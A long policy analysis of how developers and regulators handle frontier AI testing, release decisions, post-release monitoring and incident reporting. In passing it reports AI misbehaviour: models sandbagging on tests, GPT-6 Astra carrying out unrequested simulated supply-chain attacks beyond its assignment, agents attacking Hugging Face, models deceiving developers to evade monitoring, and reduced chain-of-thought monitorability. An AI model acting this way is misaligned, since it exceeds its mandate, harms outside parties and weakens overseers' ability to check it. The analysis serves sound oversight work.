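Anthropic's trigger for internal models matters most when a company uses its strongest model for months before releasing it. The trigger applies to risks from sabotage and automated research. Anthropic must publish its analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so a slow conclusion delays the deadline. The regular Risk Reports provide a partial check, because they must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research and review earlier decisions to use such models internally.

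Early triggers were more mechanical. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of further improvements. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more computation, so doubling both computation and algorithmic efficiency would be a fourfold increase. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the threshold.

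In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the required buffer. Some tests also omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company concluded that the three-month interval encouraged rushed testing, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed buffer because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise figure.

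Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* applies the revised trigger, which required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The 2026 rewrite replaced this with Risk Reports at regular intervals and extra analyses for significantly more capable models. The current policy attaches no number to "significantly more capable", so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model meets that condition, though they can easily check whether a report appears on time.

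New evidence can also change an assessment when the developer has no new model. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of unintended model behaviour from very low to low after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators including METR and Frontier Design tested it beforehand. The company measured the model's dangerous abilities without the additional safeguards in the public product. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones.

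As a precaution, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as if it had crossed the CB-1 threshold and applied the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that check conversations in real time and block dangerous help, exemptions for trusted users, and continual searches for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models it had conservatively placed at CB-1. In its summary of Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model, the company admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has crossed that threshold.

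For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below the threshold, and the two performed similarly across its evaluations. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 for dangerous abilities found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for the rare specialists in the CB-2 scenario.

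Much of this conclusion depends on expert judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case for the older model depended on failures seen when people worked with it. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR could identify dated from May 2026. Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5 refers back to those failures, so it also depends on human testing. Human testing can reveal poor scientific judgement that a benchmark would miss, but outsiders cannot repeat it as easily.

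If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider range of biological work and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Opus 5.5 was not found to have reached CB-2, so the plan did not apply to it. Anthropic still gave it the expanded biology safeguards used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These safeguards restrict research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

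These safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the Opus 5.5 safeguards impede their research.

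Opus 5.5 did not reach the AI research threshold either. It scored 55.8% on real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI. It reports that METR's testing was consistent with this conclusion.

Anthropic gave the same CB-1 and CB-2 answers for two smaller models released shortly afterwards, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but chose narrower safeguards for them. It judged both much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop novel weapons, so it left out the expanded restrictions on biology research. The strength of the safeguards therefore depended partly on how close Anthropic thought each model was to CB-2, although its policy sets no intermediate threshold for that judgement. It also tested Haiku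 5.5 less thoroughly, using only automated biological and chemical tests, because the model was not at the frontier.

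## Testing before release and the decision to release

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5, let outside evaluators test it, and then decided for itself that the model could go on sale. Every regime in force leaves that decision to the developer. The regimes mainly regulate the work done before the decision, and the EU's Code of Practice does so much more closely than the American laws.

### What evaluators get under the EU Code

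The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that have signed it to complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the European market. They identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The chapter also calls for lighter tests during development, at points that each company chooses and justifies in its framework.

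In the full assessment, evaluators must be as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. They must also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

An appendix lists what evaluators inside and outside the company need. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), the numbers it computes internally, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator may learn only that the model refuses to discuss a pathogen, not how much help it could give. Evaluators should also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results. They also need engineering support, because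 a software bug or an unnoticed refusal can make a model look weaker than it is.

The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing, for most risks and methods. This figure is an example, so a company can argue for less. Four working weeks is a long time to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs, although several evaluators can work in parallel.

Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators with expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper security. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise they could learn what was in the test, and later scores would mean less.

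There are two exceptions. The first covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. The second covers companies that have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Such a company may go ahead without one, but it must count the missing check as an added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

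Companies may have good reason to use the second exception. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, found that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. It also found that assessors design their studies differently because the field lacks technical standards. The Forum's members would benefit from a generous reading of the exception, but the Code provides for a shortage of assessors, so its drafters evidently expected one too. A signatory that tests without outside assessors has to justify this to the AI Office.

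### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The first exception spares developers from repeating a full set of outside tests on every small model. Suppose a company has taken a large model through the whole assessment and now wants to release a cheaper, weaker one. It can use the large model as a "safe reference model" if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
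- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies separately to each risk, so a new model might be exempt from external tests for biological weapons but still need them for cyberattacks.

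Anthropic relied partly on a similar comparison, with Mythos 5.1, when it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2. If a developer using this kind of comparison underestimated the earlier model, it will probably underestimate the new one too, and lightweight benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

The Code also accepts as a reference any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025, the date the Commission published the text, provided that the developer knows the model well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. This probably has little practical effect, since a new flagship will easily outscore a model from early 2025 and so fail the second condition.

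If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped. This rule does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

### The model report

The developer sends the results to the European AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It describes how the developer reached its decision and whether external evaluators influenced that decision. It must contain all the test results that bear on the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only its model's best behaviour, and let the AI Office check whether a low score came from inability or from a faulty test.

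The report also compares the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place. The difference shows how much the company relies on its safeguards. The AI Office should be able to see when the underlying model is dangerous and the product is safe only because filters block certain requests.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version without delay. This is looser than METR's summary of the duty, which is to submit the report before the model goes on the market. The interim version must cover the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results or the external evaluators' reports. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before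 the AI Office sees the evidence that it is safe.

The rule is stricter for later changes. If a company deliberately alters a model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the altered version. It must also normally send an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

The value of these reports depends on who reads them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had written the rules assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, and they warned that the EU's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

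### Transparency reports in the American states

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* instead requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must also describe other steps it took to follow its framework and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It may report that none were, because the law does not require outside testing. If a developer does use outside evaluators, the law sets no minimum for their access or time.

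Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that developers may include the required information in a system card or model card, the technical report that usually accompanies a release. The Illinois law encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

| | EU Code of Practice | US state laws |
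|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | The public |
| Latest date | Market placement, or 15 business days later with an interim report | Deployment |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role |
| Time for evaluators | At least 20 business days as a guide | No rule |
| Results | All those relevant to the risks, with samples | A summary |
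| Condition for release | The developer finds the risk acceptable | Whatever the developer's framework requires |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy's finding that "transparency alone is insufficient". The argument is strongest for risk assessments, because anyone can check whether a report appeared on time, but a reader of a summary can't tell whether the developer gave up too early on eliciting the model's capabilities.

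One advantage of the American approach is that outside experts can question a developer's tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. A biologist who reads a public report can object to a test that the developer's staff and a government office both thought adequate. The AI Office receives far more detail, but a company that has signed the Code must publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

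### Government testers

Two government bodies test frontier models before release, and both depend on the developers' cooperation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works under agreements with five developers, which do not include Meta. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes this work as testing for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The programme began under President Biden and continued after the change of administration.

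Britain's AI Security Institute began with a similar promise. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models. Although the institute has no regulation to enforce, it has hired technical experts from those three companies, and the EU Code's drafters presented it as an example for the AI Office.

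One of its tests shows what a government evaluator can contribute. Before release, the institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters that block dangerous cyber requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks compromise software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

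The figures show that the model tended to go beyond its instructions, which a test of ability alone might miss. They do not predict how often the product would attack anyone, because the whole environment was a simulation and customers do not get the unfiltered model. The institute reported the figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the release. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but customers could not have taken them into account at launch.

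Neither body can make a company wait for its results, and a developer that disagrees with them can release the model anyway.

### Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

The American government came closest to demanding a pre-release review after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, in April 2026. Anthropic gave access only to a restricted group. Giving defenders such a tool first lets them fix their software before attackers gain the same ability. The advantage is temporary, since other developers may soon build equally capable models and may be less careful about who gets access.

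Anthropic's scaling policy, which has no cyberattack threshold, did not require this restriction. The company decided on it separately, for one model. California's law would not have required it either, although it probably required a transparency report. Under that law, access mainly for testing does not count as deployment, but a company that uses a model to search its own software for flaws is doing more than testing the model.

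President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI in May but postponed it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Trump signed a revised text on 2 June. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* traces the order to the emergence of new frontier models and calls it a notable departure for an administration that had consistently resisted measures it thought might impede innovation.

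The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. The first was a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The definition uses neither training compute nor biological risk, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

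The second was a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. This resembles the Mythos release, with the government added as the first user.

The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners. The order sets no period between the partners' access and public release, so the public launch could follow a day or many months later. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer can offer two days or decline to take part without breaking any rule.

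BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The final figure works out to about 21 business days, close to what the EU Code suggests for evaluators. Fourteen days would have allowed ten business days.

Tech Policy Press reads the order as explicitly forbidding the "FDA for AI" approach. The clause it refers to only prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and could not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), sees a turn towards evaluation before deployment and expects the voluntary framework to have "mandatory implications". A developer that sells to federal agencies, for example, may find it awkward to refuse them early access.

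The order does not say how the new process relates to CAISI's existing agreements, though Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may build on them. The NSA has the power to decide which models are covered. The director of the institute that houses CAISI has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce. The White House added the Secretary to the consultation after the May draft.

### Who can stop a release

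The first check on a release is the developer's own rule. Signatories of the EU Code promise to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for test errors and safeguard failures. If the risk is too high, they must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, then assess it again. In the United States, a developer must keep any promise in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards. METR puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

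The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It can also impose fines. But it does not approve models in advance, and the model report may reach it only on release day or later. In most cases, then, the Commission would be removing a model that people already use, which is harder than delaying a launch. A recall also achieves little once a developer has published the weights.

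American legislators twice considered going further. Besides its release ban and shutdown duty, California's SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol before training and a risk assessment, subject to third-party audit, before release, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The shutdown duty would have helped most during training and internal use, when the developer still controls every copy. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

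New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition, which later amendments removed, would have let courts consider whether a model was too dangerous to release. Under the surviving state laws, courts can consider only whether the developer published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework.

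One argument against banning the release of models that pose unreasonable risk is that there is no agreed method for deciding which risks are unreasonable. A developer might learn that its judgement was wrong only when a court said so. A vague ban could also discourage companies from running tests whose results might later be used against them. But without a ban, a developer with a weak framework can lawfully release a model that most experts would hold back.

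The federal government can still act through other laws, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Those controls limited who could use the models but did not prohibit their release.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Because outsiders have so little power over releases, much depends on the companies' own promises. The best known was Anthropic's pledge to pause, which the company dropped when version 3.0 of its scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

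The argument for this condition depends on what competitors would do. Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead and stops for six months to improve its safeguards. The dangerous ability then arrives six months later, with better protection. If a less careful company is level with Anthropic, the same pause doesn't delay the ability, because the other company reaches it first. Anthropic also loses customers and some of its influence over how the industry behaves.

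The weakness of this reasoning is that it removes the promise when it would have mattered most. A company with a long lead can wait without falling behind, so it hardly needs a pledge. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would stop, even if all of them thought the risk too high. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and a company under commercial pressure has reason to judge it small.

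The pledge had also been useful to competitors, who could point to it when they considered a similar commitment, and to employees, who could hold the company to it. California might have been able to enforce it too, if it formed part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53. That law had taken effect less than two months earlier and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

In the policy's favour, a promise that the company no longer expected to keep would have given false reassurance. The current version also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk assessment that depends heavily on the competitive argument. This makes the argument visible and places a real check on it, though both bodies belong to the company's own governance. The title of Transformer's report on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), proved premature, because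 OpenAI halted some of its own work that summer.

### GPT-6 Astra: from suspicion to release in 27 days

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

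OpenAI applied stronger controls before it was certain they were needed, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls while the tests continued.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider halt. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. These measures covered more than Astra, so they cannot all count as steps in the decision to release it.

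On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the model two days later. It first offered Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and business customers over the following days (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

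| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Treats Astra as possibly Critical and pauses internal work without stronger controls |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in deployment-focused training |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Confirms the Critical level and limits access to full cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Begins releasing Astra to selected organisations |

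Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches Critical can still be released, but it needs different safeguards. The decision to launch therefore depended on whether the refusals and access limits would hold. The British institute tested a version without the cyber filters, and its results give some idea of what could happen if the refusals and access limits failed.

OpenAI did not need outside approval for the launch. The federal framework was voluntary, and California required OpenAI to file a report but not to get permission. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a month and could not have used them until Astra was on the European market.

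In Europe, the classification means that OpenAI now has to describe a level of cyber ability beyond Critical and the safeguards a model at that level would need, unless it already uses separate tiers for the EU. This is because the Code requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, and Critical is the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework.

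## Monitoring after release and during internal use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the assumption that its refusals and access limits would hold, and needs monitoring to find out whether they do. "Monitoring" can mean three activities. Misuse monitoring looks for misuse by users, such as repeated questions about a dangerous pathogen from one account. Action monitoring tracks what the model does, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools and little supervision. Risk monitoring looks for signs that an earlier safety assessment is out of date, such as a new jailbreak or a tool the model did not have during testing.

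A company can do one kind of monitoring well and neglect the others. A filter that catches almost every question about weapons won't detect that an agent working inside the company has gained access to a system it doesn't need. The EU's Code of Practice covers risk monitoring most fully, and the American state laws concentrate on assessments of internal use. Neither explains in detail how to monitor an agent's actions, so developers largely decide how to do it.

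### Gathering information under the EU Code

The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines post-market monitoring as lasting from a model's market launch until its retirement. The main purpose of this monitoring is to show whether a risk the company accepted at launch might have become unacceptable. Signatories must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it has. They also continue the lighter tests they began during development.

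The Code lists eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, and searches of forums and known malware for signs of how people are using the model. Signatories must take the list into account, but no single method is compulsory. They must, however, monitor the model inside their own products, as OpenAI must with ChatGPT. For products that other companies build on its model, OpenAI may have to rely more on reports from those companies and their users.

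One suggested method is to monitor aspects of a model that outsiders cannot see, such as a chain of thought hidden from users. Outsiders can check this reasoning for signs of trouble only if the company gives them access.

### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also let outsiders keep testing the model after release. They must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. As with testing before release, the duty does not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, but the Code doesn't define an adequate number, so a company could argue that a handful is enough.

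The Code protects these evaluators more explicitly than those who test before release. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, unlawfully access sensitive user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally lets the company delay publication for no more than 30 business days. The company can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

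Before release, a company needs permission to store or analyse the evaluators' results. After release, it may do so without permission, but only to assess and reduce risk, and it still may not train on the tests unless the evaluators agree. There is a reasonable case for the looser rule, because a flaw in a released model already puts the public at risk and the company needs to understand it quickly.

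### Updating the model report

When findings from monitoring undermine the reasons a company gave the AI Office for accepting a model's risks, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, apart from any parts that are still valid, and update its model report. The cause may be a change in the model or in how people use it. Better testing methods may also show that the original evaluation missed something. A serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model can be grounds for an update too.

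The Code sets no fixed deadline for updates of this kind, only a "reasonable amount of time", unless the company is deliberately changing a model on the market. The company has five business days after approving an update internally to give the AI Office access, so a slow approval process postpones the deadline. For updates too, the company can send an interim report first and delay the full one by up to 15 business days.

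For a company's most capable models there is also a regular deadline. METR describes a duty to engage external evaluators at least every six months for these models. The Code reaches roughly that result indirectly. The six-month duty is to send an updated model report, which must contain the results of a full risk assessment, and a full assessment normally involves external evaluators. The company does not have to send the update in any of these cases:

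- The model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access have not changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

The default is therefore to evaluate a model again every six months, though developers can avoid this in several ways. The deadline is most useful when a model changes gradually. A developer that improves a model slightly every month might decide each time that the change was too small to undermine its safety case, but after six months it has to assess all the changes together.

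The exception for unchanged models may be a weakness, because a model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if users discover a better way to combine it with other software. The general duty to update the report covers such a discovery only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the safety case. The six-month deadline doesn't require the company to look for such discoveries while the model is unchanged.

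### Why internal use became a regulated stage

Rules that start at release don't cover harm from internal use, when a model may have more access to company systems than it would when customers use it. OpenAI's agents were under internal evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's legislature had anticipated this kind of risk and required frameworks to cover the possibility that a model might circumvent oversight during internal use.

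The California and New York laws also cover purely internal models, which ML Strategies takes as a sign that legislators want to regulate development itself, not only consumer products. The laws partly support this reading, since large developers must explain how they review risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", just as they must before deployment. But the laws do not define extensive use or require anyone outside the company to approve it.

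The EU Code also covers internal use, but gives the AI Office less regular information about it. Signatories promise to proceed with any use of a model, including internal use, only if the model's risks are acceptable. Post-market monitoring begins only when the model goes on the market. The model report must then describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If a company kept its strongest model in-house for a year, the AI Office might learn little about that use until launch.

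### Quarterly summaries in the American states

The three state laws fill part of this gap. They require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The laws differ in who can change that schedule and what the state may do with the summaries.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
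| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, on the most natural reading |
| Different schedule | The developer sets it and informs the state in writing | The developer requests it and the office must agree | The developer proposes it and the agency must agree |
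| Express power to share summaries with other public bodies | No | Yes | No |

California gives developers considerable flexibility over the schedule. The text in AGORA requires an alternative schedule to be "reasonable" but does not require the state's consent. A developer could propose two summaries a year and follow that schedule unless the state objected that it was unreasonable. In New York, the developer would first need an agreement. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider seeking one that reduces the number of filings.

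According to the National Law Review (2026), current guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services ordinarily gives developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to submit the summary. For the first full quarter under the law, January to March 2027, the summary is due by 30 April. The next two are due by 30 July and 30 October. Large developers must also register by 1 January 2027, through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae (2026) reported.

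Illinois appears to require quarterly summaries before it requires the framework that would set out when and how to assess internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the law includes the summaries. The version that the Illinois General Assembly published before the final law gives them no separate start date, so they appear to begin with the law in January 2027. The framework requirement begins a year later, although in practice the large developers already need such a framework in California.

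The phrase "any assessment" also limits what the states will learn. None of the laws fixes how often a developer must assess its internal use, what tests the assessment must include, or how long the summary must be. A developer must follow its own framework, which might require an assessment every quarter or only before a model's first extensive use. In the second case, a summary might have little new to report for months. Developers don't have to send logs of what their agents did, so officials will see the company's conclusions and perhaps little of the evidence.

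All three states keep the summaries confidential and restrict which officials can read them. This is reasonable because a summary might describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. But it also makes the quality of the summaries depend on officials who can recognise a weak assessment and are willing to ask questions. The New York State Senate's text at least lets the office share summaries with other public bodies, including the Attorney General. It also lets the office include anything relevant to model safety in its annual report, subject to confidentiality limits. California's annual report covers critical safety incidents, so it need not mention internal-use assessments.

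### What the state laws leave to developers

The state laws contain few other provisions on monitoring. California's ten framework topics include identifying critical safety incidents, which a developer can hardly do without monitoring its models, but they do not include user monitoring or routine testing after release. The findings that open SB 53 instead describe incident reporting as a way to monitor a model's effects after deployment. Incident reporting can capture only effects that somebody notices and that are serious enough to count as incidents.

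Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so no new report is due if researchers discover a year later that the unchanged model is far more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer may still have to act under its own framework. Outside evaluators also have no right of access after release under the state laws, so they may have to test the public product with all its safeguards in place.

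### What developers monitor in 2026

Developers have their own reasons to look for misuse, and they examine whole accounts as well as single messages. A question about a virus may come from a student, but a series of questions from the same account, each a step closer to making a weapon, is more worrying even if every question looks acceptable alone. Account-level monitoring also gives the company more ways to respond, from restricting certain functions to closing the account. However, it requires the company to keep and analyse more of what people write, which is why the EU Code suggests logging methods that protect privacy.

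OpenAI monitors sequences of actions by agents that work on a task for a long time. Copying a file is an ordinary step in many tasks, but it may be part of a theft if the agent has just searched for passwords and then contacts an outside server. Checking each step separately might not reveal this.

OpenAI also aims to monitor the model's reasoning in all workloads connected to tools. Reasoning can show why an agent took a step, and sometimes what it intends to do next, so a monitor may raise the alarm before any damage occurs. The method depends on monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from the information it has. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Under the EU Code, information about this kind of problem may belong in a model report, and one example it lists is a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

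These disclosures show what a company has decided to look for, but they are weak evidence of how much it finds, because a company can count the accounts it has closed but not the misuse it failed to detect. Planted test cases can help estimate how much a monitor misses, though they may not resemble what real attackers or agents do. The wording also matters legally, because California could enforce a promise in a large developer's framework to monitor every agent much more easily than a stated aim to do so.

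### When anyone can download the weights

Most of these methods assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing the conversations, linking them to an account or checking what an agent is doing. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If monitoring later reveals a serious danger, the developer cannot recall the copies people already have.

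The EU duties still apply. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the text, reproduces a clause that exempts open-source models from the Code's documentation measures unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open model that does pose systemic risk therefore has to monitor it without the usual sources of information. The American duties change less, because the developer still controls the model during internal use and the state laws require little monitoring after release.

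Developers of open models must rely more on public evidence. They can search software repositories, forums and malware for signs of misuse, invite reports from users, and support independent research. Outsiders can do some of this work better with open models than with closed ones, because they can examine the weights directly and repeat tests without permission. But public forums contain only what people choose to post, and criminal groups running private copies have no reason to post about their use.

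Developers of open models have to do more of the work before release. Under the EU Code, safeguards should suit the way a company distributes its model and withstand attempts to remove them by further training, so the developer of an open model should test altered versions as well as the original. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first. A company can offer the model through its own servers for a few months, watch how people use and misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This gives the company monitoring data while it can still correct a mistake, but the data cannot show what people will do once they can retrain the model themselves.

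Publishing a model's weights can also change other companies' duties. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A developer that wants to use this exemption therefore has to track its competitors' open releases as well as its own models.

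## What must be reported as an incident, how fast and to whom

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer has to decide whether the law requires a report. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that someone has already died or been injured. The EU requires reports of a "serious incident", which covers much more. An event can therefore require an urgent report in the EU when no American state requires one.

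### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic ...".
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

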